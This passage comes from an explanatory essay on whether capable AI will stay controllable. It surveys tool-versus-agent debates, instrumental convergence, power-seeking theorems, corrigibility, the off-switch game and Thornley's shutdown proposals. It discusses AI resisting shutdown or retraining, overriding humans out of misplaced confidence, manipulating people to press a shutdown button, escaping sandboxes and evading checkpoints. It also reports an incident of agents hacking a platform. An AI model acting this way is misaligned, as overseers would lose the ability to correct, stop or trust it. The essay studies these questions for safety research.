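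The case depends on whether a collection of services can compete with a unified agent. Grace explains that it might not, because a system without goals may do nearly all of the intellectual work but still needs a person to look at the objective and decide what to ask for next. A goal-directed system automates that step. Customers who want to save that labour can connect the services in a loop and let software choose what to do next, which turns the collection into an agent.

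Drexler did not deny this. He accepts in his book that people could build dangerous agents and misuse services, so he holds a modest form of the no-goals belief. In his more recent *AI Prospects* essays, he still describes AI as a resource that people can organise in many ways, not as a single entity.

Developers now use one general model for translation, programming and thousands of other jobs, where Drexler expected many specialised services. But they usually run the model as many separate sessions, each with its own task and tools, and a session with a narrow task resembles one of his services. The resemblance weakens as tasks get longer and agents acquire more tools.

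### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is much more worried than LeCun or Drexler, but he has made one of the most detailed proposals for AI without goals. He and his colleagues described the proposal, which they called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

Scientist AI would have two parts. The first would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the second would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a chemical plant's new process is safe, the system might estimate a 3% chance of an explosion within a year. It wouldn't try to prevent the explosion or persuade anyone of its answer, because its training would reward good explanations and accurate probabilities regardless of what people did with them.

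Such a system could also supervise an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. A limit of 1% would prevent the agent from starting the process at the chemical plant.

The argument for the proposal is that understanding the world and acting on it are different abilities, that developers can train the first without the second, and that a system with only the first has no reason to resist shutdown. The main difficulty is that developers may not be able to separate the two abilities so cleanly. A very capable predictor might need to choose which experiments to run or how to use its computing time, and a developer who trains it to make those choices well is training it to pursue an outcome.

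Scientist AI might also stay non-agentic only as long as its users want it to. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make them rich and have software carry out each answer. The combined system would be an agent even if the predictor had no goals.

Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's view that even a safe method needs governance to keep it from becoming a "tool of domination". He also said that companies were investing heavily in agents because that was where they could make money fastest. He thinks that people could build capable AI without goals but that the leading companies are building something else, so he doesn't hold even the modest form of the no-goals belief about AI in general.

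### How much agency the market wants

Grace defends the tool view differently, with an argument that works even if most capable systems are goal-directed to some degree. It starts from utility maximisation, which means always choosing the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes, given what the agent believes. Such an agent has a use for almost any resource. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

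No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too hard. Grace's argument is that AI will stay a safe distance from one:

1. Danger comes from systems that behave much like utility maximisers.
2. Systems with much weaker goal-directedness can do most of what customers want.
3. Customers have reason to avoid strong maximisers, which cause damage whenever their objective differs slightly from what the customer meant.
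4. Therefore, the market will probably favour systems well short of the dangerous end.

Similarly, she notes that employers often prefer employees who predictably follow rules to those who promote the company's success in unexpected ways.

Some researchers expect agents to drift towards maximisation anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort and so has reason to fix them. Grace gives an example in which the fix fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks that such failures are probably rarer than successful fixes, but that nobody has measured how strong the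 pressure towards consistency is.

The third premise is weaker than the others because, as Grace acknowledges, some of the harm falls on people other than the customer. Customers will therefore tend to buy systems with more agency than is good for society. A company might well buy a trading system that earns it a fortune, even if the system occasionally destabilises a market.

Grace also described what the world would look like if she were right, so her argument is easier to check than most. People would mainly want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. AI systems that did have goals would act like a competent manager trying to make Walmart profitable, and would rarely do anything shocking. Her description of demand looks doubtful in 2026, given the money that Bengio sees going into agents. Her description of behaviour could still be right,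 because an agent can work for hours and remain far from a maximiser.

She holds the modest form of the belief, though not very firmly, since she warned that others might be able to fill the gaps she listed.

### Training compared with upbringing

The best defence of the obedience belief is a comparison between machines and people. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun argued that AI would be much easier to control than humans or companies. Laws and education influence people only from outside, through rewards and punishments for what they do, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

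Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, developed this idea in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023):

1. Parents and employers cannot see or edit anyone's brain, and they still manage to produce mostly decent people and mostly cooperative employees.
2. Developers can see every weight in a model, calculate how changing it would affect the model's answers, and test copies of the model in as many situations as they like.
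3. Models absorb human norms from the text they learn from, before anyone trains them to do a job.
4. Therefore, developers should find it easier to give a model acceptable aims than parents find it to raise a decent child.

The second premise is true, and no parent has anything comparable. Grace lends some support to the third. She argues that the distance between human values and the values a model learns need not be zero, since people also differ from one another without disaster. In older arguments for AI risk, a programmer writes down human values and forgets something vital, such as boredom. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Image generators, which learned faces from examples, almost never make that mistake.

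The comparison with parents also assumes that developers' extra access lets them influence a model's aims, and not just its behaviour in training. Developers can see every weight without understanding what the weights do. They can reward only what they can check, and a model that behaves well because it is being trained earns the same reward as one with the intended aims. Grace recognises this danger and says that if it is real, d could be almost any size.

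Belrose and Pope argue that a model that maintains a secret plan is using part of its network for something that earns no reward, and that training would put that part to better use. This is a good argument against elaborate plots, but it is weaker against a small difference in aims that has no effect until the model faces a situation unlike its training. Such a difference takes up almost none of the network's capacity during training.

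In 2019, Bengio suggested that very capable systems might foil people's attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could build equally capable systems to set those objectives, and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one model produces images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that discriminators are biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the other model trains against it, that model ends up producing one kind of image that passes the test. An AI that judges another AI's behaviour could have the same weakness.

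Belrose and Pope are confident that AI can be controlled because of the way developers train language models. LeCun considers that method unsafe and wants to replace it with a design that nobody has yet built at scale, so a sceptic can't simply combine his argument with theirs.

Belrose and Pope expect AI to stay obedient, but they still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. That would make the risk much smaller than many researchers fear, though still worth some attention.

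LeCun came closer to the absolute form in October 2026, when he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. He also discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. He said they should have been in sandboxes, environments sealed off from other systems, but the sandboxes were badly designed and had holes. He called such incidents totally preventable.

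He may be right about the sandboxes, but the agents did as they were asked only in the literal sense. Developers build sandboxes to keep agents from reaching outside systems.

LeCun's explanation is also an example of what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice, so people should work on those failings and needn't spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Torben Swoboda and his fellow philosophers reply that a determined defender can trace any accident to somebody's mistake, which makes the claim true of every technology and useless for preventing the next accident. In the case of the sandboxes, someone would still have to work out what capable agents do when they find a hole, which means studying the scenarios that the argument was supposed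 to make unnecessary.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people can stay in control of AI, but they guarantee nothing about what goes on inside a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between improving AI methods, building products with them, and getting those products adopted. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes much longer because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, since hospitals and airlines need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

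Their argument for control builds on this:

1. AI can do great harm only if people give it power over important systems.
2. People give it that power gradually, after it has proved reliable in less important work.
3. Engineers already have many ways to limit unreliable components, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-outs.
4. Therefore, people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of how to give it the right aims.

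Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the classic story of an AI that wrecks the world by taking an instruction too literally. They argue that a system that misreads instructions so badly would fail at much smaller tasks first, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

The argument depends on its second premise, which could fail in two ways. A system might behave well in small tasks because they are small, and behave differently once it has more power. Or people might skip the gradual stage. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow an AI company that uses its newest agents in its own research. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the argument here, because the agents belonged to the company that developed them and no customer had to adopt anything. But LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, which is the kind of ordinary safety engineering failure that Narayanan and Kapoor would look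 for and that better engineering could fix.

They hold the modest form of the off-switch belief, which doesn't treat control of AI as guaranteed. They describe their view as partly a prediction and partly advice, and the advice would be pointless if control were certain.

In late 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast and ends badly. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This concession turns much of the dispute over control into a dispute over when such systems will arrive.

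### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Other sceptics accept, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence is possible and that its goals might conflict with people's. They reply that people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
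2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction and whether to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Pinker advised people simply not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. In 2023, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would have reason to preserve humanity until machines could run the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were exterminating them and would turn off the computers.

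Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many locations. It could also make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

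This reply is strong if the AI is superintelligent, because a superintelligence by definition has whatever skill it needs to get past each checkpoint. It is much weaker for any lesser AI. One that is excellent at programming but poor at deceiving people over long periods might fail at several checkpoints. The reply also does not show that an AI would become superintelligent without anyone noticing.

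Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, because people face it while they still have the advantage. To pass it, they must recognise that an AI is dangerous before they finish building it, and then agree not to build it. Some abilities of new models have surprised their developers, and competition gives companies a motive to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

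The dispute between LeCun and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shows how hard it can be to recognize a checkpoint. In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading developers to slow their race because he feared they could lose control of their systems. LeCun rejected the warning within days, and in October he called Amodei deluded. Both men know the technology well, but they disagree about whether the industry is anywhere near a checkpoint.

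The argument's conclusion is as ambiguous as the "can" in the off-switch belief, because people who are able to intervene may still fail to do so. Pinker and Schmidt don't distinguish between being able to intervene and actually intervening, and their wording is close to the absolute form of that belief. Richards and colleagues are more modest. They accept that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, and they want governments not to build such weapons.

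Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, when he told a meeting of chief executives that AI poses an existential risk. He was thinking mainly of people who use AI to do harm, and an off switch does little to stop them if they control it.

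## The case that capable AI will be hard to control

Like the beliefs it opposes, the agent view has a modest form and an absolute form. In the absolute form, any capable AI will resist being turned off. In the modest form, people are likely to build capable AI as agents, most goals would give an agent some reason to avoid correction, and nobody yet has a dependable way to remove that reason. Much of the support is mathematical, but nearly all of the mathematics describes ideal agents, which always choose the best option by some consistent standard, and no existing language model does that.

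### The debate over tool AI

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the few organisations working on AI risk. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute built a powerful agent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the agent's goals. But he objected that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

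Karnofsky's model for an alternative to agents was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step, calculating the action that would score highest on some measure. The tool then reports that action and its likely results to the user, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always write the tool version. He saw no reason for such a program to deceive its user, because nothing in it would make deception score well.

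One objection was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that people reckless enough to do that would not apply a theory of safe goals either, so security measures were needed to stop anyone from launching a dangerous agent. He also thought that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since practically all software could run as one. That claim about software was doubtful even in 2012, when car computers already adjusted the fuel mixture without the driver's approval and trading programs placed orders far too fast for anyone to approve them.

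*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply and makes two arguments. The first is economic. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. A person who approves every action also slows the system down. If human checks take up half of the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. Checking can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

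The second argument is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a system must find the exact temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 to find the answer to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range with every test and needs about 10. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

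Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only reporting. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough training to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out safety. A system that is slightly better at its job but much harder to stop may be a bad choice for its buyer, and especially for everyone else.

The economic argument has held up better than the argument about learning. Language models get much of their knowledge in pre-training, from a fixed body of text and without taking any actions, which looks more like Karnofsky's tool than like AlphaGo. But that text is full of people pursuing goals, so models learn to imitate agents, and scaffolding turns the imitation into actions. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern described being struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could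 imitate an agent after training only to predict text.

A tool AI could easily become an agent for another reason. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan would consider every resource its user has, and the most capable of these may be the AI itself, so its honest answer might be to let the AI carry out the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on extinction risk, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

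Karnofsky later moved a long way towards the agent view, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. One reason was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. He came to think this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also assumed that programmers would be able to see how an advanced AI reached its conclusions, but deep learning made this unlikely.

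But the larger reason was that he came to trust the experts' silence less. He had supposed that AI researchers ignored the institute because they knew of a strong objection, probably the one about tools. When he met more of them, he found that most had no worked-out objection and that none seemed to be using his. Their lack of one is not evidence that the distinction between tools and agents is unimportant. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, and Bengio's Scientist AI is a recent attempt to realise it.

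### Why an agent would protect itself

If people do build agents, those agents may try to avoid being switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". A shorter version, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He argued that the robot would try to prevent people from turning it off, because then it could play no more games. It would also try to break into other machines and copy itself, because more computers would help it play better. He compared it to a sociopath obsessed with chess.

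In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This is a claim only about what is possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

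Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults in a modern country file a tax return, whatever they want from life, because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of other things, not because they have an urge to file. Stuart Russell made the same point about his coffee-fetching robot when he said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, a line that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats.

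A small change to Russell's example shows how this reasoning differs from a survival instinct. Suppose a second robot is certain to fetch the coffee if the first one is switched off. An animal with a survival instinct would still struggle, but the first robot would have no reason to, because the coffee would arrive either way. Its only reason to stay on was that the task depended on it.

The strength of that reason also varies. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being shut down each month. If its task takes an hour, it has almost nothing to gain from interfering. If its project takes ten years, it has about a 70% chance of being shut down before it finishes (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), so it could gain a great deal. Interference also has drawbacks, including the risk that people notice and respond. Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but whether that reason outweighs the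 others depends on the case.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's goals. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books has reason to resist any change that would make it want to burn them, because its future self would then work against its current goals. The argument therefore applies to retraining as well as to shutdown, since retraining is an attempt to change a system's goals.

LeCun and Drexler both found tasks that end reassuring. Bostrom thought a limited goal might not be enough to make an agent stop. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made 32. It could keep counting them and acquiring equipment to count them better, as long as no other action scores higher under its goal. But this depends on the goal including no penalty for using resources. Each new check adds less certainty than the one before, so even a small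 penalty for using time or electricity would eventually make stopping the better choice. A designer could prevent the problem in this example by including that penalty.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, and Alex Turner and four colleagues later gave the first widely cited proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, meaning no other behavior would earn more reward. They define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from there across many possible sets of rewards, so a high-power state is generally a good place to be, whichever set applies.

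In the simplest case, an agent chooses one of ten permanent outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If the outcomes have ten different rewards and those rewards are shuffled in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in one-tenth of the shuffles. In the other nine-tenths, the best policy is to stay on. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments with the right symmetries. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten by a ghost leads to a single ending and surviving leads to many, so avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions.

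The result is about optimal policies and a count of reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. They could choose one from the tenth in which shutdown is best, or add a penalty for interfering, as LeCun proposed. The count also depends on how the model divides up the world. If it treated staying on as a single state, there would be two endings, and the share of reward functions that favor staying on would fall from nine-tenths to half.

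In a second paper, published in 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar results hold even when an agent isn't optimal. They hold for many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can point the agent at different targets. The results still don't show which target training will produce, and Turner has warned against using the theorems to predict how trained networks behave.

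The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested instrumental convergence by imagining a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires. He found that it would lean towards three kinds of choice:

- *Choices that leave less to chance.* A sure outcome can be anything from terrible to wonderful, whereas a gamble over many outcomes averages out near the middle. When there are several options, the best one is therefore more often a sure one.
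- *Choices that preserve its desires*, as Bostrom had predicted.
- *Choices that leave it more choices later*, which is close to what Turner and his colleagues proved.

Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, where he raised five challenges to the leading theorems. In the ten-state example, an agent that would rather not be switched off has more power in Turner's sense than one that is off, but this doesn't show that it would disempower humanity. Someone would also have to show that taking power from people is among the agent's options, that it is better for the agent than the peaceful alternatives,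 and that the agent could succeed.

Defenders of instrumental convergence have two good replies. One is that resisting correction requires much less than Gallow and Thorstad ask for. An agent inclined to preserve its desires has a reason to avoid retraining, and one inclined to keep its options open has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would leave it with none. These inclinations are enough for step 3 of the basic argument, though not for a catastrophe.

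The other reply is that real goals won't be random. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult jobs, for which money, computing power and continued operation are useful, so real agents might be more inclined to seek these things than Gallow's agent is. But companies also train agents to accept instructions and stay within limits, which can have the opposite effect. A theorem about random goals doesn't show which kind of training will matter more.

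In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thought the claim might predict little, because people often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If he is right, the argument is weaker for today's agents than for agents that could plausibly defeat everyone else.

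### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

If most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, a designer might try to cancel that reason. Nate Soares and three colleagues studied how to do this in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents people from pressing it nor gets them to press it, and otherwise does its job well. They also wanted any new agents it builds to have the same properties.

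Suppose an agent gets 8 points for finishing its job and 3 for shutting down when someone presses a button. It gains 5 points by blocking the button. If the designer raises the value of shutting down to 10, the agent gains 2 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The obvious fix is to add exactly 5 points to the original 3 for shutting down, which makes the two outcomes equal.

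This leaves an agent with no incentive to preserve anyone's ability to switch it off. It has no reason to fix a broken button, and it will build a helper program without a button if that saves it a hundredth of a point. Soares and his colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the result as a robot that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

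### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, started from a different assumption. Their robot's only aim is to do what is best for a particular human, but the robot is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it has three options. It can act at once, which is worth the expected value of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action to the human and wait, so that the human can switch it off.

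A perfectly rational human permits the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, because the human's decision gives the robot information about U, and free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected result.

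Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U being +10 and a 40% probability to U being −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by keeping its off switch, even though nobody forces it to and it has no rule about switches.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Acting without permission becomes the better choice once e exceeds 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot, and for one that is just as confident but whose action could do more harm.

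| What the robot believes about U | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Acting wins once e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | 0.34 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in the first two rows, the robot waits for the human as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's proposal is to be bad. A robot that is 95% sure its proposal is good will therefore override anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. In the last row, the robot is still 95% sure, but it is much more willing to ask because the possible harm is ten times as large.

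In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, the human errs less when more is at stake. The probability that she permits an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational person. With β = 5, she makes the wrong decision 45% of the time when U is +1 or −1, but only 12% of the time when it is +10 or −10. This favours the off switch more than a fixed error rate would, because she errs most often when mistakes do little harm.

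They write Δ for how much better waiting is than the best alternative. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human permits the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her real interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. When the second term is larger, the robot stops waiting for her decision.

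A machine sometimes shouldn't let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has good information about what it ought to do, and the toddler has little idea whether it is driving safely, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

This result helps both sides. It gives sceptics an example of an agent that pursues a goal, has no built-in rule of obedience and still has a reason to keep its off switch. The agent view is therefore false as a claim about all possible agents. The result also supports LeCun's broader point that the choice of objective matters a great deal.

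A robot has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more confident about what they want, and no reason if they are poor judges of what it proposes. Both conditions seem likely as AI becomes more capable, which supports the agent view. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from.

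### When deferring stops paying

Overriding the human isn't a failure in the game if the robot's beliefs are accurate, because the robot acts only when it expects her to be better off. The danger comes from misplaced confidence, which can lead the robot to bypass the off switch that exists to correct such mistakes. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, but actions of this kind turn out well only 60% of the time, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot values acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, so it acts. On the true odds, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.

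Ryan Carey made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The paper gives examples in which a programming error in the robot's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey thought that shutdown should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs being right.

The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, an AI agent might not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs in the standard way. Under some other decision rules, including some that give extra weight to bad outcomes, an agent can prefer to avoid information. Second, even an agent that values learning may doubt that deferring to people will teach it what they really prefer. A person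 can press the off switch because of a false rumour, or permit an action because she misunderstood the description.

The robot may also have better sources of information than the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game this decision is the only way the robot can learn about U. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A robot that has already learned everything it can from people gains nothing by asking them again, even if it is still uncertain.

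Two later papers changed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and the particular formula for human error as unrealistic. It showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows, and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown.

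The first example, with its 60% chance of +10, shows why. Suppose the robot can see whether U is positive and the human cannot. If the robot always waits for her decision, her best policy is to permit everything, which is worth 2. If the robot instead acts when U is positive and switches itself off otherwise, the result is worth 6. Letting the two communicate doesn't always restore deference, and in some cases limited communication makes the robot defer less often when both sides play as well as possible. An AI that has read a million lines of code is in roughly the robot's position when its supervisor has read only a summary.

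### Thornley's design for agents without a stake in shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the problem that Soares and his colleagues had left open. He proved three theorems showing that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. The theorems also suggest that agents will give up more to control the button the more they care about the distant future, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to manage long projects.

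One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposed dropping this condition. A person choosing between careers as a doctor and a musician may have no preference, and paying doctors one dollar more wouldn't settle the choice. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would settle it. The bonus that Soares and his colleagues considered makes the agent exactly indifferent, so a hundredth of a point can give it a preference. A real lack of preference would be less sensitive to such small changes.

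Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent collects coins and has a 50% chance of being shut down early and a 50% chance of being shut down late. It will have 5 coins if it is shut down early and 9 if it is shut down late. It can spend one coin to interfere with the shutdown button, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%.

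An ordinary agent compares averages. It expects 7 coins if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6 if it interferes, so it interferes. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for early and late shutdown. Interfering would leave it with 4 coins instead of 5 if shutdown is early, and 8 instead of 9 if it is late, so it leaves the button alone. It still has reason to collect coins efficiently for as long as it runs.

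Thornley and four colleagues tried a version of this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where the agents could press a button to delay shutdown. The training gave an agent less reward each time it repeated a running time. The agents learned to choose between shorter and longer runs nearly at random, and to collect coins well in both. This shows that training can produce the pattern in a toy world, but a language model that works on a company's servers for a week has far more ways to influence how long it runs, and the training would have to cover those too.

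*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. Each of the robot's possible actions comes with an extra instruction to shut down or not, and the robot can block its own shutdown, cause it or defer to the human. The shutdown command works as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. On a "non-Archimedean" scale, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, so no amount of coffee could outweigh a command to stop.

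Even if Thornley's design works, it only removes the agent's reason to interfere with the shutdown button. The agent could still do harm while it runs, and somebody would still have to notice the problem and press the button in time.

### From ideal agents to trained models

Turner's first theorem applies to optimal policies, the off-switch game to a robot that maximises expected value for a human, and Thornley's theorems to agents with orderly preferences. Nobody has proved any of these results for language models. A language model has no explicit list of probabilities for what its user wants, and its choices can change when someone rewords the question. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot already aims to serve the human, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

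Omohundro studied ideal agents because he thought competition and self-improvement push real agents towards the ideal. Circular preferences waste effort, and others can exploit them by offering the agent a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it poorer. He expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, until it behaved like a rational economic agent.

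Grace's example of a failed repair shows that this process can go wrong. Omohundro also accepts that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is exploiting. Perhaps the greater difficulty is that a rational economic agent needn't care about the things that would make it dangerous. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. An AI that always scores following the latest instruction highest, even an instruction to stop, would have consistent preferences and no reason to stop people from switching it off. To predict that a system will resist control, one needs evidence that it steers towards particular outcomes in the world and keeps doing so when people try to redirect it.

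## Do AI systems pursue goals?

Someone who doubts that AI systems pursue goals may doubt that they can carry out long tasks without help, that they keep to an aim when circumstances change, or that they have aims nobody gave them. Systems now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and the better ones keep to an assigned aim fairly well. It is much less clear whether they have aims of their own, because the best-known evidence for such aims depends heavily on how researchers word their questions.

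### How METR measures long tasks

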